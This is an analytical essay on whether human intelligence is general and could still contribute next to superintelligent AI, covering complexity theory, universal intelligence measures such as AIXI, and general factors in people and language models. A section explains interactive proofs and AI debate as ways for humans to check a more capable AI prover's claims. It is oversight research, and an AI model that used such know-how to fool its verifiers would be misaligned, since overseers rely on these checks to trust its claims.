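In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue that McGinn confuses two kinds of limit. Representational closure means that people could never produce the true theory of something, while psychological closure means that they might have the true theory but never feel that it makes sense. Quantum theory may be an example of the second kind, since physicists use it without grasping it intuitively. McGinn's evidence is mostly about bewilderment, so Vlerick and Boudry think it supports only psychological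 closure.

They don't claim to have shown that humans can represent every truth. But their distinction matters for work with machines, because people could test and build with a theory an AI had discovered, even if it never felt natural to them. They also point out that intuitions change. The ideas that the Earth moves and that invisible organisms can kill people once seemed as absurd as quantum theory does now.

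### Executing steps without understanding them

In the LessWrong discussion, one participant says he could probably compute A(5,5), a value of the Ackermann function, with an infinite notebook and infinite time. The function grows so quickly that this number would not fit in the observable universe, even with one digit written on every atom. Working through the steps would not give him any sense of what the result meant. Another participant cites the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book. Similarly, someone who worked out an AI's output by hand might write down a brilliant proof without knowing what it was about.

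Deutsch's defenders reply that he is talking about explaining, not computing. That is a fair reading of him, but if explaining is more than computing, the fact that people can carry out any algorithm does not show that they can explain everything. The solid argument for the weaker form of universality therefore does not extend to understanding. The stronger form, which does cover understanding, depends on Deutsch's disputed dilemma.

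A more practical objection concerns working memory. One participant argues that limited memory also limits which theories a person can entertain, so a difference in the amount of memory becomes a difference in kind. Another replies that people can create as much memory as they need. But writing an idea down only stores its parts, and a reader still has to take them in a few at a time.

People get around the limits of working memory mainly by grouping ideas into single concepts. Once a student understands what a derivative is, they can think of that one concept instead of a page of reasoning, which leaves room for other ideas. Whether people could understand everything a machine thinks therefore depends partly on whether every important idea can be divided and grouped in this way. Mathematics suggests that a great many can, although mathematicians may favor topics where this works.

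Some things seem hard to simplify by grouping their parts. The forces between atoms in a protein follow known rules, but the protein's shape depends on thousands of interactions at once, and nobody can work it out just by thinking about the list of its components. People understand the principle but need a computer to find a particular protein's shape. If much of a superintelligence's work were like this, people might have a good general idea of what it was doing but be unable to improve any single step, so their marginal contribution to those steps would be close to zero.

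A participant in the same discussion suggests getting past the memory limit by gradually adding hardware to his brain until it felt like part of his own mind. He might then come to understand anything, but he could not explain it all to his present self, just as he could not explain semiconductor physics to his kindergarten self. This makes universality more plausible for enhanced humans than for unenhanced ones.

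### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, which reports both sides, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialized and that its apparent generality is an illusion. He said people play chess badly, for example, because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

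Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but he described brains and current AI models as "approximate Turing Machines", which could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess.

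LeCun and three co-authors responded in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, limits on memory, time and attention leave people able to handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They say that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, and that people don't notice their blind spots because they cannot perceive them.

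Hassabis's argument is about what a brain could do with unlimited resources. LeCun's is about what it can do with the resources it has, so only his is relevant to how useful people would be next to a machine. But a machine could also handle only a "tiny sliver" of all possible problems. A rule that gives a yes or no answer to every combination of 300 yes-or-no inputs has to cover about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most such rules have no pattern, so a computer could store one only by listing every answer, and no computer could be large enough. How useful people would be depends on how well the AI's sliver covers the problems people care about, and whether the human sliver includes any of those problems that the AI's leaves out.

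Someone's view of how general human intelligence is also doesn't determine whether they think AI will make it negligible. Musk, who predicts that human intelligence will fall below 1% of the total, took Hassabis's side, according to Goldfeder and colleagues. LeCun considers human intelligence narrow, yet he has argued that people would stay at the top of the food chain even if AI became far more capable. Both combinations are consistent, because what people could learn in principle is separate from how much they will do or control.

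### What equality in principle costs

Suppose an AI needs 10¹⁸ basic operations to reach an answer, about as many as the largest supercomputers do in one second. A person doing one operation a second, without rest, would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. If all eight billion people alive could share the work perfectly, they would need about four years. If they made one mistake in every million steps, the calculation would contain a trillion errors.

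So people can be able in principle to work out anything a machine can, yet be far too slow to keep up with it. Universality therefore doesn't refute the claim that the human share will become tiny. It also does little to show that people would still make a marginal contribution, since a person who needs 32 billion years to reach the machine's answer adds nothing by working on it.

Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that gaps of this size count as differences in kind. He compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. If the number grows like n² or another fixed power of n, the method takes polynomial time, and computer scientists generally regard it as efficient. If it grows like 2ⁿ, the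 method takes exponential time, and even problems of modest size become impossible to solve in practice.

How much a machine gains from speed also depends on this distinction. If a method needs n² steps for a problem of size n, a machine that works 10¹⁸ times as fast as a person can handle a problem a billion times as large in the same time. If the method needs 2ⁿ steps, the size increases by only about 60, because 2⁶⁰ is roughly 10¹⁸. If the person could reach size 20, the machine could reach about 80. To get much further, it would need a better method. A more intelligent machine might find one, but for many important problems nobody knows whether an efficient method exists.

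### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

People may be able to check results that they could never have found. A person factoring 8,633 by hand can try dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and will succeed on the twenty-fourth attempt, with 89. Someone told that the factors are 89 and 97 can confirm this with one multiplication.

The gap in difficulty between multiplying and factoring grows quickly with the length of the numbers. Multiplying two 125-digit numbers by the school method takes 15,625 single-digit multiplications plus some addition, so a patient person could do it in a few days. Recovering those two numbers from their 250-digit product by trying every possible divisor could take around 10¹²⁵ attempts. Much better methods exist, but Aaronson notes that even the fastest known one is inefficient in the technical sense, and that most internet encryption depends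 on this. Nobody has proved that an efficient method is impossible.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check efficiently. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check even if it was hard to solve. If P and NP were the same, every problem whose solutions could be checked efficiently could also be solved efficiently. Aaronson compares this to everyone who can appreciate a great symphony being able to compose one. He reports that essentially all complexity theorists assume the two classes are different.

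In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel considered a machine that could decide whether a statement has a proof of length n, taking time proportional to n or n². He wrote that such a machine could completely replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Gödel thus gave an unusually precise condition under which human intelligence would be negligible in a large part of mathematics.

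But even if P and NP are different, a machine could be so much better than human mathematicians at the cases that interest them that they would have nothing to add to the search. The difference would mean only that no efficient method solves every case of the hardest NP problems. In general, checking a solution would still be easier than finding one.

#### Questioning a stronger mind

The computer scientist Paul Beame describes NP as an interaction between an all-powerful prover and a verifier with limited time. The prover supplies a solution, and the verifier checks it. In the 1980s researchers explored what would change if the verifier could ask the prover a series of questions, chosen partly at random. The questions should let an honest prover convince the verifier of a true claim but give a dishonest prover, however powerful, only a small chance of passing off a false one. Repeating the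 test can make that chance as small as needed.

The class of claims that a prover can establish this way is called IP. Adi Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, showed exactly how large this class is. *Lecture Notes 22*, from a course at Boston University, dates the theorem to December 26, 1989. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes the question of who would win certain games if both sides played perfectly, and checking the answer directly could mean following an astronomical number of lines of play. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *IP = PSPACE*, use such games to explain the theorem, and call it surprising that a verifier with so little time can check so much.

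The method turns a claim into arithmetic and tests it at random points, which makes lying difficult. For example, suppose a prover claims that 2x + xy + 3 adds up to 20 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 17.

1. The verifier asks for the total over both values of y, as a formula in x. The correct formula is 5x + 6, which gives 6 and 11 for the two values of x and so reveals the total of 17. To defend 20, the prover has to give a false formula, such as 8x + 6.
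2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 10. The false formula gives 86, whereas the correct one gives 56. The prover now has to defend 86.
3. The verifier asks for the original formula with x set to 10. The correct answer is 10y + 23, but its two values add up to 56, so the prover has to lie again, perhaps with 40y + 23.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7, and works out the original formula for itself. The result is 93, but the prover's formula gives 303, which exposes the lie.

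Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random number is very unlikely to land where the false formula and the correct one agree. The same idea works for more complicated formulas. With two variables the verifier could have added up the four cases, but with 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ cases to add up and only 100 rounds of questions.

In the original theory, the prover has unlimited computing power, which no real machine has. Later research looked for proofs that are practical for both the prover and the verifier. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems could debate a question in front of a human judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) designs forms of debate in which the honest side can always win with a feasible amount of work, even against an opponent with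 unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops methods that need only one prover, for computations that can consult an outside source of answers.

### Claims that no proof can settle

These methods work only for claims with an exact meaning, such as "these are the factors of this number." The claim "this is a good plan for the city" is not exact enough. Someone can replace it with a precise claim about traffic or costs, but the proof then covers only the replacement. Similarly, an AI could prove that a program meets its specification even if the specification leaves out something people wanted.

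Letting a computation use human judgments relaxes this requirement a little. It could help if a large question can be divided into smaller ones that people answer reliably, but not if people disagree about what is valuable. It also would not supply concepts that people lack.

Checking matters mainly for whether people could follow what machines do and keep some power over it. People who can verify a machine's claims, even claims they could never have produced, can refuse to act on those that fail. This works only if people are able to refuse, and no theorem guarantees that they will be.

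People would add little to an AI's work just by checking it. Confirming a correct result doesn't improve it, and ordinary software can already check formal proofs without human help. People would add more if they caught errors that the AI and its software had missed, or if they made better choices about what to prove.

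## Whether intelligence can be defined as a single quantity

Most claims about how far machines will pull ahead of people treat intelligence as a quantity, like height or speed. The tests on toddlers and apes gave different rankings for physical and social tasks, so there doesn't seem to be one obvious natural scale. Someone could still define a scale by averaging the results of some tasks, but would have to justify the choice of tasks and the weight of each. The most ambitious definition includes every task that a computer could simulate, to try to avoid choosing.

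### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal definition. Intelligence, they wrote, measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had already worked out the theory behind their formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

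- π is the agent. It can be anything that chooses an action in light of what has happened so far, such as a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
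- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on one fixed computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

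In one of their sample environments, the agent can go up or down and earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. The reward halves with every round, which keeps the total below 1. A simple learner that only records which action has earned the most reward on average will do poorly, but one that also remembers its last action can find the pattern.

The environments have different weights because no one can divide a finite total equally among infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. If a test shows 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next number, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when k is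 5.

The score therefore depends more on how many kinds of task a system can handle than on how well it does any one of them. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score very low, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue could do nothing else. The simple learner that fails at alternating up and down would score higher.

### AIXI and the limits of computation

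The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined a few years earlier. It is the formal version of the universal AI that Genewein and colleagues place beyond superintelligence. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with the same weights as in the formula. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that made the observation likely and lowers the rest. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

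AIXI is the best agent on the weighted average, but not in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. A system that starts with knowledge of roads would drive far better than AIXI, which starts with none, but would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

Neither AIXI nor the score is computable, because K isn't. Finding a program that describes an environment proves only that the shortest such program is no longer than the one found. Proving that no shorter program works would require knowing what every shorter program eventually does. Some run forever, and Turing's work implies that no general method can identify all of those. Even if K were known, working through every possible future would take far too much computing.

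This is a smaller problem for a definition than for a test. Legg and Hutter compared their definition with that of randomness, which is exact even though no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random. They suggested estimating an agent's score by testing it in randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) took up this estimation problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and warned that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

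Nobody knows the exact score of any real system, including people, on Legg and Hutter's scale. Legg and Hutter thought a person would do well in extremely simple environments but couldn't say how well in complex ones, since much of the brain is specialized for handling information from human senses. They considered it possible that people would not score very high compared with some learning programs. Their scale is the most rigorous available and has a maximum, but because the human position on it is unknown, we can't use it to measure how far above humans a machine would be.

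### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the computer it runs on. This hardly matters for measuring complexity, because a translation program lets one machine run another's programs, so switching machines changes K by no more than the translator's length. But the weights are powers of two, so if the translator is 100 bits long, switching machines could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

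Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents scored higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how large the effect can be when the machine is not simple.

If the AIXI that is optimal for some ordinary reference machine goes left as its first action, we can define an environment in which going left first brings no reward ever and any other first action brings the maximum reward. We can then choose a new reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Under the new machine, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that goes right once and then does nothing scores at least 0.999.

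Leike and Hutter also proved more generally that any computable agent, even one that always does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable choice of reference machine. They concluded that the score is "entirely subjective" unless someone can identify a natural reference machine.

Such contrived machines are hard to exclude by a rule, even if nobody would choose one and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural. One could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, explains, one would then have to choose the standard machine.

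The proofs show that the formula doesn't settle the ranking by itself, but they don't show that sensible choices of machine would disagree about every pair of agents. A system that learned quickly in nearly all simple environments would probably beat random play on any machine that a computer scientist would call natural. Sensible choices might disagree about two systems with different strengths, and people and AI systems may well be such a pair.

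The preference for simple environments is also open to question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, now use the score as a guide and don't apply it literally. They mention that it could be restricted to tasks "of current and future human interest". That would make it more relevant, but someone would have to choose those tasks, and the original formula was meant to make such choices unnecessary.

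### The no-free-lunch theorems

A different mathematical objection is that no agent can be generally intelligent. The computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s that any two optimization methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts equally.

For example, suppose a program is given two digits, each 0 or 1, and must predict a third. If all eight three-digit sequences are equally likely, then 1, 1 is followed by 0 as often as by 1. A program that looks for patterns will be right half the time, and so will one that guesses at random or always guesses 0.

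The standard reply to the no-free-lunch theorem is that real problems have regularities. The sun has risen on every recorded day, and a method that expects it to rise tomorrow does better than one that expects the opposite. Legg and Hutter point out that the theorem doesn't apply to their score, because they don't weight environments equally. They accepted that some other theorem might limit what computable agents can achieve, but knew of none.

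The theorem establishes that every successful learner relies on assumptions that suit its surroundings. It does not support the idea that people must keep an advantage in some useful area. Averaged over all possible problems, people also do no better than random guessing, yet human intelligence is still useful.

### Skill and the ability to learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by performance alone. He separates skill at a task from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A fair comparison of two systems has to account for what each knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks were from anything it had met before.

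Developers can make a program skilled by giving it built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. Chollet's example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it. The program was more skilled than almost everyone, but it gained far less from each hour of practice than an ordinary teenager does. Today's language models are much broader than the systems Chollet was criticizing, but the distinction between skill and efficiency of learning still applies to them.

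Legg and Hutter's score is higher for agents that learn quickly from experience, but it doesn't depend on how much computing they use. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that no one would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

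The choice of definition affects where people might still be useful. A machine that learns slowly can become better than any human at established work with plenty of training data. On a new task with few examples, the faster learner has the advantage, and that could be a person. A person's advantage may not last, because once one machine has learned the task, its developers can copy the result to all the others.

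Chollet also rejects an absolute scale, comparing intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim well, so a single fitness score makes sense for humans, but even the fittest human would die within minutes on Venus. He also argues that human thinking is more specialized than it looks. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a page, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

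Chollet therefore recommends measuring AI against human abilities on human tasks, because those are the tasks people understand and care about. But he sees no reason to think that human learning is as efficient as learning can be, and he expects that people could build systems more intelligent than themselves.

### Whether minds are too different to rank

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) goes further than Chollet. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, because thinking consists of many abilities that vary independently. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would call it smarter than a person. Kelly predicts that AI systems will exceed people in many respects but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares them to industrial machines, which together can beat people at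 any physical feat, although no single machine beats an average person at everything.

Kelly's comparison works against him if the question is whether people will still be needed, because a factory owner needs only some machine for each job, not one machine that can do everything. He also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a general mind will always lose to specialists. That is plausible for two designs with the same resources, but it doesn't follow for a machine with vastly more memory and computing power than a brain, or for a collection of specialist programs that passes each problem to the right one.

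Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more careful version of the case against ranking. They describe AI as "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns. For example, some image classifiers identify objects reliably but fail when someone alters a picture in ways people can't see. Later experiments suggested that these programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't detect, although many critics had taken the failures as proof that the programs understood nothing. Humans have strange failures too, such as optical illusions, and people don't usually treat these as proof that humans lack intelligence.

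Chilson and Schwitzgebel mainly argue that any way of weighting different tasks is arbitrary. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another that is about equally plausible would give a very different figure. They also predict that people will probably keep some strengths as long as human minds are designed differently from AI. This separate claim is weaker, because a difference in design makes different strengths likely when two systems are at similar levels, but it does not prevent one of them from improving until it is ahead on everything.

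Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace such disputes to assumptions that researchers seldom state. Realists believe that intelligence is a single universal capacity that science can discover, and that systems can meaningfully be ranked by how close they come to it. Pluralists believe that there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and its surroundings. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by keeping track of distance and direction, which works well on featureless ground but would fail in a forest. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem, navigation, in different ways, while a pluralist would say that they solve different problems.

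When larger models improve steadily on many tests, realists see progress toward general intelligence, whereas pluralists see improvement on those tests. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has a drawback. If every successful way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything, and other properties, such as how dangerous a system is, become more useful to study. A pluralist can therefore reject the word "superintelligence" and still share all the worries of people who use it.

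### An example with three agents

Numbers make the disagreement about weights easier to judge. Suppose three agents each attempt 100 mathematical problems, 100 medical diagnoses and 100 disputes between neighbors. The table shows how many of each type every agent handles successfully, along with two weighted averages. The first average gives mathematics 60% of the weight and the other two types 20% each. The second gives mathematics 20% and the others 40% each.

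| | Mathematics | Diagnosis | Disputes | Average, mostly mathematics | Average, mostly the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95 | 60 | 40 | 77 | 59 |
| Agent B | 60 | 70 | 80 | 66 | 72 |
| Agent C | 100 | 75 | 85 | 92 | 84 |

A research institute might reasonably use the first average and a town council the second. Agent A scores higher than B on the first and lower on the second. If diagnosis and disputes get equal weight, the order changes when mathematics makes up about 42% of the total weight. Nothing about the agents determines how much weight mathematics should get, so whether A or B is more intelligent depends on what the ranking is for. The choice of weights would matter less if agents that did well on one task also tended to do well on the others.

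Agent C is better than A and B at all three types of task, so it ranks first however the tasks are weighted. This relation, called dominance, does not require a single scale. If B is a person and C is a machine, the fact that intelligence has many dimensions does not help B, who is behind on all of them. The arguments of Kelly and of Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply to the comparison between A and B but have little bearing on C.

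However, the size of C's lead depends on the weights. C is 15 points ahead of A on the first average and 25 on the second. The table also doesn't show whether B could help C. If B gets 10 of C's 25 wrong diagnoses right, and the two can tell which of them to trust in each case, they will get 85 right together, compared with 75 for C alone. If B is right only when C is right too, B adds nothing. B is certain to add nothing only if C does at least as well as B on every case, which is a much stronger condition than having a better average on each type of task.

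Whether one agent dominates another also depends on which tasks are included. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another over all computable environments. If one agent does better in some environment, the two must choose differently at some point, and someone can define another environment that rewards only the other agent's choice. For example, a chess tournament could give its whole prize to players who resign on the first move. So there will always be some task that people do better than any given machine, though it may be a task nobody wants done.

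### What "a thousand times smarter" would require

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished three kinds of scientific concept, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies them to this debate. A classificatory concept, such as "warm", sorts things into groups. A comparative concept, such as "warmer", puts them in order. A quantitative concept, such as temperature, assigns them numbers. Dominance justifies only the comparative statement that C is more capable than B, and does not assign a number to the capability of either.

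Measuring intelligence with numbers is not always enough to show how much more intelligent one mind is than another. To say that one mind has a thousand times as much intelligence as another, we need a scale whose zero means none at all. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as a day at 10 degrees, because zero on that scale is only the point where water freezes. To say that one gap in intelligence is larger than another, as Yudkowsky does when he puts the village idiot and Einstein close together, we need units that mean the same all along the scale. No accepted measure of intelligence across different kinds of minds has either property.

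Legg and Hutter's score illustrates the difficulty. Leike and Hutter consider it natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores exactly one half. No agent can reach 1, so on this scale even AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible, is less than twice as intelligent as the random agent. Stretching the scale would give a larger ratio, but the theory gives no basis for choosing how far to stretch it. Claims of exponential growth in intelligence have the same weakness. If only the order of the levels is meaningful, relabelling levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 makes steady progress look exponential without any change in the machines.

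Chen believes a universal definition of intelligence is possible, and proposes one based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions. Chen also complains that, although many people expect AI to surpass humans, no one can clearly explain how wide the gap would be. The new definition would not solve this by itself, since someone would still have to decide which predictions count and how much each one counts.

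Ratios make sense for speed, memory, energy use and the number of copies. A machine that runs a thousand times faster gives the same answer in a thousandth of the time. But this doesn't translate into a ratio of ability, because the same speedup can help much more on one problem than on another. In a fixed time, it lets the machine handle inputs about 32 times as large if its method takes n² steps for an input of size n, but only about 10 units larger if the method takes 2ⁿ steps.

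## Whether abilities rise and fall together in people, animals and AI models

For more than a century, psychologists have studied whether people who do well on one task tend to do well on others, and AI researchers now apply the same statistical methods to their models. The more strongly abilities are correlated, the less an overall ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted.

### How to calculate a general factor

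A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Suppose many people take ten tests, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. A method called principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person:

1. Rescale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1. Variance is a measure of spread, and the ten tests now have a total of 10.
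2. The tests are all alike in this example, so the best weights are equal. The plain sum of the ten scores has a variance of 10 from the tests themselves, plus 90 × 0.5 = 45 because they go together, which makes 55.
3. Larger weights would inflate the variance without limit, so the method requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1. With ten equal weights, this divides the variance by 10 and leaves 5.5.
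4. The first component therefore holds 5.5 of the total of 10, or 55%.

The other nine components account for 5% each. If the tests were unrelated, each of the ten would account for 10%. Psychologists use the term "general factor", or g, for the component that many test scores share.

When all the correlations between tests are positive, the first principal component has positive weights on every test, whatever the cause. The general factor therefore summarizes a pattern without identifying its cause. It also describes only how test takers differ from one another. If everyone's scores doubled, the correlations would stay the same, and so would the factor.

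### Why people's scores go together

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. He inferred that a single general ability contributed to all of them. In the 1993 book *Human Cognitive Abilities*, John Carroll reanalyzed more than 460 sets of test data and found the same pattern throughout. He placed the general factor at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as memory below it and many narrow skills below those. The general factor typically accounts for a little under half of the variance in a set of tests, so someone can still be good with words and poor with shapes.

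Most psychologists accept the correlations but disagree about their cause. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) traces the argument back to Spearman and a rival, Godfrey Thomson. Thomson showed that test scores could correlate without any single general ability. If the mind has thousands of small, independent processes and each test draws on a random half of them, any two tests will share about half their processes, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. Ten such tests would produce the 55% component above.

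Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006. In their model, abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow, as reading builds vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. The equations come from ecology, where biologists use them to model species that benefit one another. In a simple version with two abilities, each ends up at an independent limit plus a quarter of the other's level. This mutual help alone gives the two abilities a correlation of 0.47.

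Scores collected at one time fit all three explanations about equally well, but the explanations have different implications for machines. If Spearman was right, there may be one underlying quantity, and a machine could have far more of it than any person. If Thomson or van der Maas was right, there is no such quantity, and a machine could become better at everything only by improving many processes, or by improving some that then help the others.

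### The evidence in other species

Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the animal research in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017). They found fairly good evidence of a general factor in mice and rats, where individuals that learn one task quickly tend to learn others quickly. The results for primates were more mixed. When researchers reanalyzed individual scores from the toddlers and chimpanzees Herrmann and colleagues had tested, they found no general factor in either species, though scores on the spatial tasks were correlated.

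Such studies are hard to interpret because a frightened or well-fed animal may do badly on every task for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Even a clear general factor among mice would only describe how mice differ from each other. It couldn't be used to compare a mouse with a chimpanzee, because the tests that separate quick mice from slow ones may be meaningless for chimpanzees.

### General factors in AI models

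AI models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported in 2024 that scores from 591 language models on 12 tests all correlated positively and produced a strong general factor. The same year, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analyzed about a hundred public models in *Observational Scaling Laws* and found that one component accounted for roughly 80% of the variance on standard benchmarks, far more than in people. The component is also useful for prediction. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested it as an intermediate step in forecasting how well models would perform as agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

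The research group Epoch AI uses a related method to compare models that have never taken the same tests. Anson Ho and colleagues set it out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and it is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on about forty benchmarks. The method comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's score depends on one number for the model and two for the benchmark:

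score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 73% on a hard one. Neither has taken the other's test, but model C has taken both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and a to 1 for both benchmarks, A's capability is 1 and C's is 2. Since C scored 50% on the hard benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty is also 2, so B's capability is 3. With enough overlapping results, a computer can place every model and benchmark on one scale, even though most models have taken only some of the tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the method, Anthropic has its own version that includes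 internal benchmarks.

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scores about 154 in Epoch AI's data, with a confidence interval of 152 to 158. The best score rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before. That acceleration depends on the spacing of the scale, which the formula sets by assumption, much as the designers of IQ tests choose the spacing of IQ scores.

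The index also cannot show that models have a single general ability, because it gives every model one number whether or not their abilities rise and fall together. Principal component analysis is a better check, since it can find more than one component. When Greg Burnham of Epoch AI used it in 2025, he found a large general component and a smaller one he nicknamed "Claudiness", because Anthropic's Claude models had the most of it. Models with a lot of Claudiness were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics.

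### How shared training could produce the factor

Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size and vocabulary are closely correlated because older children have bigger feet and know more words. These differences in age would produce a strong general factor, which would mostly vanish among children born in the same month.

Training scale may make AI models' test scores rise together, as age does for children's. Developers make a new model larger and train it on more text, computer code and practice problems, all at once. If differences in scale contribute four times as much variance to each test as everything else does, any two tests will have a correlation of 0.8, and the first principal component of ten tests will account for 82% of the variance. Among models of the same scale, the correlation could fall to zero and the first component's share to 10%.

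Ruan and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because within each family of models the main component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found something similar in 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A model's release date and how well it predicted text before its final stage of training together accounted for 90% of the variance in scores on the Epoch index.

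Developers also try to improve on the same benchmarks, which would make scores rise together even if the underlying skills had nothing in common. The general factor is still real, in that a company that keeps scaling its models can reasonably expect broad improvement. But the correlations may come from how companies build models rather than from the nature of intelligence, so they might not hold for people or for machines built differently.

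Adding people to the Epoch index causes a problem, because the method assumes that each benchmark has the same difficulty for everyone. If the example above had used a person in place of model C, the person might have scored 50% on the easy benchmark, because it covered obscure facts, and 88% on the hard one, because it covered everyday objects. The index would then have rated the hard benchmark as the easier of the two and placed model B below model A. So we can use a score of 154 to place Gemini 3 Pro ahead of earlier models, but not to measure how far it was above or below an engineer.

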